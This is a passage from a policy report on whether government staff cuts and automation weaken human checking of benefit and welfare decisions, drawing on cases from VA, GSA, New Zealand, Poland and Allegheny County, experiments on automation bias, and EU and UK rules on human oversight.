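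By June, GSA had counted about 900,000 hours saved, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). Automation accounted for about 400,000 of them, and the other 500,000 came from employees identifying tasks to drop or simplify. Many of those tasks may have been pointless, but under a target measured in hours, time saved by dropping a useful check counts the same as time saved by dropping a useless form.

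A million hours is roughly a year's work for 500 full-time employees. GSA's procurement arm alone now wants to hire 1,000 people, who would work about two million hours a year, according to *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis* (Robles, 2026). *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that current and former officials say the buildings service needs significant hiring to recover from the cuts. Some of the recruits may be for new work, because GSA took on a larger role in federal purchasing in 2025, but the hiring still suggests that automation has not replaced everyone who left.

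Entry-level recruits will not immediately replace experienced reviewers. HMRC, for example, moved its payroll check because temporary staff could not do it. But GSA publishes figures on hours and employees, not mistakes, so they cannot show whether its checking has got worse.

### Veterans' claims: fewer examiners, faster decisions

The dispute over veterans' benefits has better evidence, because the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) publishes accuracy figures and outside auditors examine its work. VA hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, according to The War Horse, a military news site. Hiring stopped in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of Congress, said VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners by July 2026, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

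VA's Automated Decision Support software searches a veteran's file and other federal records for evidence, then summarises it for the employee who decides the claim. It took over part of the examiners' work, but VA was using it before the staff losses. VA also planned a tool that would propose a disability rating for an employee to approve, but has paused it indefinitely.

Robert Orifici, a senior VA technology official, told a congressional hearing in July that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee". This addresses the concern that decisions are being wrongly delegated to software, but an employee who relies on the software's summary can still miss whatever it left out. In 2023 VA's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, found that the software had missed relevant evidence, which led to inaccurate decisions. VA then improved the software, and the inspector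 general accepted the improvements in December 2025. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that employees still complain that an automated tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

Budzinski also accused VA of punishing employees who miss production targets while giving them unreliable tools. If so, an examiner who suspects that a summary is incomplete has a reason not to spend an hour searching the file.

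VA processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in the 2025 fiscal year, according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*, and the average wait for a disability decision fell from about five months to under three. Software probably helped, but so did earlier hiring and an increase in compulsory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month.

VA officials told Congress in April that using more AI had not led to more errors, but Democrats disputed this, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). The accuracy figures at the time supported VA. Employees were deciding about 94 per cent of individual medical issues correctly, up from 90 per cent at the end of the Biden administration but below the 98 per cent target. Only 84 per cent of whole claims were correct. One claim can cover several conditions, and if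 each of three has a 94 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.94³, or 83 per cent.

This improvement is evidence against the simple argument that fewer examiners meant worse decisions. However, accuracy had been close to 97 per cent until early 2022, and some observers blame its fall on the thousands of recruits who needed training. Accuracy would probably have recovered anyway as the recruits gained experience, and the staff losses may have made the recovery smaller.

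Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, distrusts the figures because VA's own specialists check the claims, and would rather go by how many appeals succeed or send a claim back for another review. In a sign of trouble at that stage, the number of pending "higher-level reviews", a second look before a veteran goes to the appeals board, has doubled since Trump took office, according to Katz (2026), in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*.

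A queue can double without errors doubling. Its length is roughly the number of new requests each month multiplied by the number of months each one takes. A 20 per cent rise in requests, caused by VA deciding more claims, would double the queue if each review also took about two-thirds longer. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, says that veterans still appeal about 11 per cent of decisions. If that is right, the longer queue may be due more to a shortage of reviewers than to worse first decisions, though veterans would still wait longer to have a mistake corrected.

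VA also needs people who can check the software. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of GAO, Congress's audit agency, told the July hearing that the federal government had a "severe shortage" of staff with AI expertise. In his written testimony, *VA Disability Benefits* (2026), Thomas calls a human in the loop "vital" for overseeing data and processes and warns that errors by generative AI can be hard to detect. The number of AI uses that VA reported grew from 40 in 2023 to 367 in December 2025, so its specialists would have had more to check even without job cuts.

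### Survivors' claims that no employee decides

Orifici's assurance covered disability claims. VA also pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who died from a service-connected condition. Software grants some claims for this benefit without human involvement. It reads documents such as the death certificate, applies fixed rules, authorises the payment and writes the letter. If it cannot grant a claim, it passes the claim to an employee.

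The US Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined about 8,100 claims that the software granted between September 2023 and August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants, but by a cautious estimate at least 190 led to wrong payments, totalling at least US$2.7 million. The central estimate was 418 wrong decisions, or about 5 per cent, although it rests on only nine errors in a sample of 160.

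Nearly all the decisions or letters also had a legal or procedural fault, such as an incomplete list of evidence, though VA maintains that the decisions complied with the law. Its quality reviewers were unlikely to find such faults because their checklist for automated claims was less demanding than the one for claims that employees decided. It covered whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result, but not whether the letter contained everything the law required.

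VA replied that the checklist for employees' work is designed to find differences between people, which do not arise in software. This justifies a different checklist but not a weaker one, because software repeats the same error in every case where a faulty rule applies. In April 2020 an analyst reported that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The office in charge closed the report that month without acting, and the inspector general found similar faults in decisions from late 2025.

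Congress may not have known how much VA had automated. A 2022 law required VA to explain how its technology plans would follow several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA's plan did not disclose that software was already granting survivors' claims from start to finish.

The weaker checklist was already in use before the 2025 staff losses, so the losses cannot have caused it. Human review was also sometimes poor before then. In July 2024 someone told the inspector general that a manager in Philadelphia was letting a senior employee "blindly" approve hundreds of disability decisions a day. Even 200 approvals in an eight-hour day would leave less than two and a half minutes for each. A trained person had approved all of these decisions, and VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) blamed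 poor oversight.

### AI in federal regulations

US agencies are also increasingly using AI to make regulations. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that this could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend while the Trump administration is deregulating aggressively. Poor checking could do more damage here than in a single benefit claim, because a regulation can affect many people. So far the concern is about transparency, and it is not evidence that job cuts led an agency to issue a bad rule.

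### New Zealand's plan to cut 8,700 jobs

In May 2026 New Zealand's government announced that it would cut 8,700 public service jobs by 2029, about 14 per cent of the total, and save NZ$2.4 billion. In *Deploying AI could cost more than employing people*, Andhov describes AI as the official reason for the cuts. In *Is the NZ government sleepwalking into its own automation scandal?*, Sinclair (2026) puts the cuts at roughly 8,500 jobs and says the savings would come over four years.

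Both articles are opinion pieces that criticise the plan, and neither gives a figure for how much of the saving depends on AI. Some of it could come from agencies doing less. Andhov, a law professor, complains that the government has published the expected savings but not the cost of running the AI. Spread over 8,700 jobs and four years, NZ$2.4 billion is about NZ$69,000 per job per year. If that figure covers only staff savings, the government would have to subtract the cost of software licences, usage charges and the people who check the results.

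An agency that buys AI needs people who can understand the contract, test the system and shut it down if it makes bad decisions. Andhov's best argument is that the government is cutting exactly these kinds of back-office jobs, and that its guidance on AI is only voluntary. Sinclair adds that officials who leave difficult judgements to software may lose the ability to make them. Both warnings are plausible, but it is too early to test them.

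### Cuts, automation and checking compared

| Place | Were staff cut? | Did software take over their tasks? | Did checking get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Agriculture | Yes, according to Rojas | Proposed | No evidence either way |
| GSA | Yes, by nearly 40% | Partly, according to GSA | No published measure |
| VA disability claims | Yes, by 2,700 examiners | Partly, but the software came before the losses | Disputed: measured accuracy rose, but the queue for second reviews doubled |
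| VA survivors' claims | Not the cause, since automation came first | Yes, for some grants | Weaker checks than for manual claims, but before the losses |
| New Zealand public service | Planned by 2029 | Planned | Too early to tell |

None of these cases documents all three claims in the order Rojas's argument implies. The best evidence of weak checking comes from survivors' claims, but the 2025 job losses cannot explain the weak checking there. VA could test whether job losses weaken checking by comparing offices that handled similar claims, some of which lost many examiners and others few. If accuracy improved less where the losses were greater, staffing would be a likely cause.

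### Which benefit decisions New Zealand lets software make

New Zealand's welfare ministry was already changing its use of automation before the government announced the job cuts. The Ministry of Social Development's *Updating Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Use in MSD Processes* limits automation to simple decisions that follow fixed rules. The ministry says it will not automate decisions that require discretion, or use generative AI to make them. Software may start a review of a benefit, request information, confirm that a claimant still qualifies and, in some circumstances, stop the payment. Claimants can challenge any automated decision, and a person must then review it.

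The ministry is also withdrawing automation from food grants, dental grants and online reapplications for Temporary Additional Support, a payment for people who cannot meet essential costs. It wants staff to be more involved and to check in with claimants more often. Claimants with unusual problems may benefit, but someone who needs money for food today might prefer immediate approval by software to talking to an official.

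Stopping a benefit automatically is harder to reconcile with the ban on automating discretion. Software can apply a rule that stops payment when a claimant misses a deadline, but it may take judgement to decide whether that person has lost their entitlement or is in hospital. A person can review the decision afterwards, but by then the payments have already stopped.

The ministry expects the changes to save about NZ$158 million in operating spending by mid-2029, with annual savings reaching NZ$84 million, and to have capital costs of about NZ$8 million. It does not say how much of the saving comes from staff time and how much from lower benefit payments. The changes take effect in stages between March 2026 and September 2027, so the promised increase in staff involvement in hardship payments will coincide with government cuts to public service jobs.

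## Do officials overrule the machine? Records and experiments

New Zealand's welfare ministry is putting staff back into decisions on food and dental grants. Governments commonly promise that an official can overrule their software, but this protects people only if officials do so, and mostly when the software is wrong. Agencies' records show how often staff disagree with an automated decision, but rarely whether the staff were right. Experiments can help, because a researcher can deliberately give participants wrong advice and count how many follow it. But participants have no queue of claimants and no manager watching their figures, so they may not behave as officials would at work.

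### Poland: a written reason for every change

In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three categories, called profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software combined them with details already on file to calculate the person's "employment potential". According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, people in the middle category could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the lowest, about a third of the unemployed, lost access to most job programmes and could not appeal against the result.

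Counsellors could change the category, and 49.3 per cent of them did so at least once, but they changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles. Each counsellor had an average of 234 clients, so this was one or two changes per caseload. In another count, the rate was higher but still below 4 per cent.

A counsellor who changed a profile had to spend time typing a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decisions, reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

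Interviews were short, averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to complete. The following year, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. If a justification took five minutes to write, changing a profile would have roughly doubled the time a counsellor spent on that person.

Each change also moved the results slightly away from the split the ministry had planned. An internal ministry report from 2013 set a goal of placing about 60 per cent of the unemployed in the middle category and 20 per cent in each of the others, partly for "economic" reasons. Officials adjusted the scoring formula until it produced roughly those shares. In 2015 they changed the goal to 70 per cent in the middle category and 15 per cent in each of the others, which they expected to move more than a tenth of the unemployed to a different category.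 A counsellor could correct one person's category but had no way to question how the ministry had divided the money.

### Disagreement that leaves no record

The low rate of changes overstates how obedient Polish counsellors were, because they could influence the result through the answers they entered. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so for a homeless person one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if employers were likely to object to the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Staff also had to decide what to enter when someone was willing to commute for three hours a day, but only for good pay.

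Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it openly, and that some worked around it. Adensamer and colleagues cite similar research from other workplaces, where staff avoided decision software if they could and accepted its results without question if they had little say. An auditor who counts only recorded overrides will miss avoidance and workarounds, and so underestimate how often officials use their own judgement.

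Counsellors' hidden judgement does not necessarily help claimants. Claimants could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, so they could not correct misunderstandings. Some counsellors made sure homeless people ended up in the lowest category whatever their score. The official training materials also encouraged suspicion, advising staff they could change a person's category if the person's attitude did not seem to match their answers.

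Polish job centre staff deferred to the software mostly because of their workload and fear of blame. Automation bias is a poor explanation, because many of them did not trust the software. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called the profiles useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The government withdrew it in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, rather than a minister, should have specified what personal data the system could use.

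### Allegheny County: screeners with a wrong score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these screeners software that scored each call from 1 to 20. The score estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove a child from the home or that someone would report the child again. If the estimated risk of removal reached 18, the software labelled an investigation "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

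A fault in the software made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so it could treat a family with a history of child welfare cases as having none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how screeners handle wrong scores when real children may be in danger, which no experiment could ethically test. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the displayed score and the screener's decision. The study covered 11,802 calls, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice in these cases.

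| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---:|
| All calls in the study, before and after the software | About 45% |
| Correct score was in the "mandatory" range, before the software | 58% |
| Correct score was in the "mandatory" range, after the software | 71% |
| Software displayed "mandatory" | 66% |
| Software displayed "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 was too low | Almost 60% |
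| Other calls with a displayed score of 11–15 | Around 30% |

The screeners investigated more high-risk calls after the software arrived, so they were clearly using it. But they overrode 34 per cent of all "mandatory" labels and 43 per cent of the mistaken ones. Because the 34 per cent includes the mistaken labels, the gap in override rates between mistaken and correct labels was wider than nine percentage points.

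Screeners were especially good at spotting scores that were too low. They investigated high-risk calls as often when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low as when the software labelled the calls "mandatory". Social workers' later decisions suggest that the screeners were right. After visiting the families, the social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that range.

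The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues did not find a similarly clear drop in investigations when the software overstated the risk. Screeners may have been more afraid of missing a child in danger than of sending a social worker to a family that did not need one. Even after their corrections, the county investigated 57 per cent of the families mistakenly labelled "mandatory". Some of those investigations were probably justified, because most scoring errors were small and a family just below the threshold could still be at high risk.

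The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model would have calculated with correct data. If the model's scores were inaccurate for a certain kind of family even with correct data, a screener who followed them would appear to have made no mistake. So the results are good evidence that people can catch errors in the data, but weaker evidence that they can catch flaws in the model's design.

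They also do not show that the county would have been better off without the software. The share of investigations that ended with no further action fell from 63 to 56 per cent after the county began using it, which suggests that it helped screeners choose cases better, despite its faults. Other changes over the same period could also have contributed.

### Time, information and authority

The two override rates are not directly comparable, because the Polish figure covers every profile, including the many that counsellors may have thought correct, while the Allegheny figure covers only calls labelled "mandatory". But the gap between 0.58 and 34 per cent is too large to dismiss, and differences in working conditions between the two places could help explain it.

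| | Polish job centres | Allegheny hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About five minutes per interview | No published average, but enough to look through the family's records |
| Other information | Mainly the interview itself | The call and the original databases |
| Permission to disagree | None needed, but a written reason that the ministry could inspect | A supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case |
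| If the official does nothing | The computer's category stands | The screener must make a decision on every call |

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to information was a key reason the screeners succeeded. The fault corrupted the score but not the databases, so a screener could still look up the family's correct history. HMRC's new staff had no second source like this in 2025, when they suspended Child Benefit on little more than a travel record. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed, and people who joined later might not be as good at spotting its mistakes. Experience cannot explain the whole difference, because Polish job centres had also chosen whom to help without their own software before 2014.

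Formal authority does not fully explain how often officials overrule the machine. Polish counsellors could change a category alone, while screeners had to persuade a supervisor, yet screeners disagreed with the machine far more often. Needing approval may have made disagreement safer, because a supervisor who approved the decision shared responsibility for it.

The kind of prediction is not a convincing explanation either. Studies of automation bias have mostly used tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a fault in a machine, while studies in which people distrusted algorithms have mostly used forecasts of human behaviour. Allegheny fits this pattern, but the Polish software also made a kind of forecast, and staff who distrusted it still left its results in place.

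Money may have pushed the two groups in opposite directions. Allegheny investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it adopted the software, probably because it had no staff to investigate more. A screener who followed every "mandatory" label would have taken investigators away from other families, so limited resources were a reason to disagree with the software. In Poland, moving someone out of the lowest category gave one more person a claim on scarce programmes, so limited resources were a reason to agree with it. Cost pressure therefore favours whichever decision is cheaper for the agency, even when that means overruling the software.

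Time, information and money all differed between the two cases, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, found that no single factor determined how well staff oversaw it. It identifies four kinds of factor, relating to policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology.

### Do people trust an algorithm more than an expert?

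The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested deference to algorithms in three experiments. Participants assessed a teacher's performance using a prediction and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments recruited ordinary citizens, in a setting where citizens can make such decisions. The third recruited 1,345 civil servants in the Netherlands, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal.

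People were not significantly more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert in any of the experiments. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as a lack of evidence for automation bias, which is reasonable if the bias means giving a machine's advice special weight. But the result does not show that people resisted wrong advice. If 40 per cent of participants followed a mistaken algorithm and 40 per cent followed a mistaken expert, the difference would be zero, but a welfare office using the algorithm would still have a serious problem.

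Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also warn that it is too early to dismiss automation bias, because officials may come to trust AI more as they get used to it. A survey that shows each participant one prediction cannot test whether people stop checking after months of correct results.

A more recent experiment compared AI advice with human advice in a military task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. The cadets had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. The paper compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had been to university. This group came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that used the same task.

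| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, in rounds where they could check it | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer after a human analyst's advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Changed answer if told the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer if told the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

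Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for AI than for a human analyst, which agrees with Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's results. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this, but they did not test the cause.

Skill at the task could explain it equally well. The public scored 52 per cent in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. If skill is the explanation, a benefits agency may prevent more deference by making sure that officials know the benefit rules than by running a course on the dangers of AI. Timing may also have contributed, because the public took the survey in 2022, before AI chatbots became common, and the cadets took it in 2025.

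The cadets trusted an adviser almost twice as much if they believed it was well tested. This was sensible, but the researchers had chosen at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the description did not predict its accuracy. A supplier's exaggerated claims about testing could similarly mislead careful officials, who may pay the most attention to such claims.

People can also make the opposite error to automation bias, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting automated advice they have good reason to follow. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

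### Following advice that fits

Officials may also follow the software mainly when it agrees with what they already believe, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. In their second experiment, they varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human again made no significant difference.

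The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the benefits scandal and the heavy publicity about discrimination had made them more careful. If so, the effect might fade as people forget the scandal. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation because it did not test a similar group of officials before the scandal.

In an experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (*‘Just like I thought’*, 2023), Dutch police officers also trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. The recommendations came from a realistic but fake predictive policing system, and explaining them did not make officers trust them more. This helps when the officer is right and the software is wrong, but it also means that fair software will not correct a prejudiced officer.

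In Allegheny County, a child's race did not seem to affect screeners' willingness to follow the software in this way. Investigations of high-risk calls rose for both Black and white children after the county adopted the software, and slightly more for white children. Screeners were also no more likely to investigate high-risk calls from poorer neighbourhoods.

Selective adherence wastes much of the benefit of having both a person and a machine. Suppose, for example, that an official and a program each get 10 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they are both right in 81 cases, both wrong in one, and disagree in 18.

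| How the official uses the program | Wrong decisions per 100 |
|---|---:|
| Always follows it | 10 |
| Follows it only when it agrees with the official's own view | 10 |
| Investigates the 18 disagreements and settles them correctly | 1 |

An official who follows the software only when it agrees with them makes the same decisions they would have made without it. The large improvement comes when officials re-examine the cases where they and the software disagree. If each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing the 18 disagreements takes six hours, compared with about 33 hours for all 100 cases.

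The saving is smaller in practice, because the official must form an independent view of every case before seeing the program's answer, as the cadets did. An agency that shows the answer first saves that time but may lose the disagreements. The method also fails if the official and the program rely on the same out-of-date record, because both will make the same mistake.

### What happens when officials have less time

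Older research, much of it in simulated cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, had already raised concerns about time pressure and automation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on automated advice. In a 2008 laboratory study described by Adensamer and colleagues, a system for diagnosing faults worked well at first and then gave wrong recommendations. Every participant failed, at least to some extent, to check it closely enough.

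Reliable software can make checking worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the software were wrong 5 per cent of the time, an official who reviews 60 cases a day would have three mistakes to catch each day. At 0.5 per cent, there would be one about every three days, and nearly all checking would seem pointless.

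These early systems were much simpler than modern AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds evidence of automation bias in newer AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It says the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

The most direct recent evidence on time pressure is *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions in pathology. It found that the AI's advice influenced people's final judgements more when they were under time pressure, as the cost argument predicts. But the conclusion rests on a comparison of two statistical models, and pathology is very different from assessing benefit claims. The West Point experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because its harder rounds changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft participants could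 see.

In the pathology experiment, people with more professional experience relied less on the AI, though this could also lead them to ignore good advice. Those who felt more confident in their AI-assisted decisions relied on it more. A manager therefore can't treat staff's confidence in their decisions as evidence that they are checking the software. Replacing experienced staff with new recruits could increase deference to the software even if the time for each case stayed the same.

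Following the software may be the best choice for an official who has very little time. Suppose the software is right in 95 of 100 cases, while an official working alone with four minutes per case would be right in only 80. Claimants then get more correct decisions if the official accepts every result. With 20 minutes per case, the official might find three of the software's five mistakes. It would be unfair to blame the official for missing them in four minutes, or to tell the public that a person had checked each case.

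Older research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that accountability can reduce automation bias, but in Poland it seems to have discouraged staff from overruling the software. Polish counsellors had to explain their decisions only when they overruled the software, so agreeing was always safer, which may account for the difference. An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the official agreed. Explaining 2 per cent of 10,000 decisions would take about 17 hours of staff time at five minutes each.

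These studies suggest that officials are most likely to defer to software when its answer stands unless someone acts, when they have only minutes and little other information, and when they have to explain disagreement but not agreement. Skilled people who can check the facts themselves defer less often. Having less time per case probably makes deference more common, given the pathology experiment, the older research and the reasons reported from Polish job centres. The size of this effect among benefit officials is unknown because none of these studies randomly assigned them different caseloads.

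An agency could measure how time pressure affects officials' scrutiny by adding test cases with known wrong recommendations to their ordinary work and varying how long they have for each. If officials with plenty of time followed 20 per cent of the wrong recommendations and hurried officials followed 30 per cent, about 300 test cases in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. With 100 officials, that is six test cases each, or slightly more because some people are consistently more careful than others. The agency would also need to include correct recommendations, since an official who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

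## Rules that require human oversight, and what they cost to follow

Reviewers catch more of a machine's mistakes when they have time, skill and a second source of information, all of which cost money. The main rules on automated decisions often require an agency to provide a reviewer but set no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. An agency short of money can therefore keep the reviewer but assign more cases and allow less time for each.

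*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, and 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion. Seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of these defined the word precisely.

### EU data protection law and the word "solely"

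Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government that wants to automate benefits decisions can use the last exception by passing such a law.

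An agency can also avoid the article by having an official approve each output, because the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. Green argues that this rewards agencies for adding a reviewer who does nothing. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 by advising that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

In December 2023 the EU's highest court went further, ruling that a credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. SCHUFA, the German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay a loan, had argued that the bank made the actual decision. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a score can count as an automated decision even if someone at the bank had real power to decide otherwise. The same reasoning would have threatened the Polish job centre profiles, which counsellors could change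 but almost never did.

After SCHUFA, an agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 has to pay for officials who reach their own decisions. It could still falsely claim to have them, because outsiders can almost never prove whether a person really made a decision. A claimant would need to know how often and how quickly officials approve the software's results, and the agency holds those records.

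The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 so that it no longer starts from a prohibition, which the digital rights group EDRi (2026) criticised. Member states seemed to drop the idea in an early draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article applies until those talks produce a law.

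### The AI Act's oversight duty, and its delay

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk AI includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Under the current wording, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output, override it in any particular situation and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

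Agencies have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A ban on overrides like the one in Australian aged care would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

The EU's AI Act would not cover many of the systems that caused scandals, because it defines AI as software that infers how to produce its output. Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's logic trees followed rules that people had written, so they probably would not count as AI, but the Dutch risk model probably would, because it learned from past cases. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so it can also apply to a simple calculation.

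The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for areas such as benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Cost was one of the official reasons for the delay. Technical standards and national regulators were late, and lawmakers thought that keeping the original date could significantly increase the cost of compliance. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the planned standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

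Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that the delay only postponed the problem. There is a good argument for waiting, since an agency with no standard to follow might pay for paperwork it later has to redo. But claimants will go another 16 months without the rules' protection.

If a model is in use before the new date and its design does not change, agencies can keep using it, and install further copies after that date, without meeting the new requirements. An agency that can't afford to comply therefore has a reason to keep an old system and avoid improving it. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

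The same amendment weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI must now "support the development" of their employees' knowledge of it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An agency could meet this duty with an online course that few people finish. The stricter requirement for competent overseers will still apply to high-risk systems.

### Can anyone enforce a duty to be aware?

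The rule on automation bias is difficult to enforce because it concerns awareness, which is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single wrong decision is rarely enough to show bias, because an official may approve a wrong result for many reasons. Researchers usually detect the bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment. Recreating an agency's working conditions in such an experiment for a court case would probably cost too much.

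It can also be unclear whether the official was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose supplier considers it fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 per cent, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who accepts this result may be deferring to the software or may sensibly think the numbers are too small to matter.

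The Act mentions automation bias only in the supplier's duties, but the agency controls some of its causes, such as workload and training. A supplier could put a warning on the login screen and claim to have made reviewers aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would not be enough because the Act requires oversight to be effective, and that agencies share the duty as far as they control the causes.

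A strict duty could also lead to the opposite error. Suppliers might design systems that encourage reviewers to reject results, since the Act names automation bias but not excessive distrust. The agency would then pay for the extra mistakes, and some claimants would lose benefits that the software had correctly approved.

The best way to address the enforcement problem is to inspect officials' working conditions rather than try to establish what they were thinking. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine the time stamps on decisions. An official who approves 40 refusals in an hour spends an average of 90 seconds on each, which is too little if the file alone takes five minutes to read. They also want the technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the duty changes as the evidence does.

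Testing reviewers before a dispute arises may cost less than recreating the conditions afterwards. A test in which reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of 300 wrong recommendations and five minutes on each of another 300 would take 125 hours, or 250 if the agency mixes in as many correct ones. Preparing realistic files would add to the cost. A national benefits agency could easily afford this, but a small municipality might need to share the test with others that use the same software.

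### Britain, the United States and Canada

Britain has relaxed the rule it inherited from the EU. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can make most significant decisions without human involvement. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive information, such as the health data in many disability claims. People must be able to learn about the decision, respond to it, have a person intervene and contest the result.

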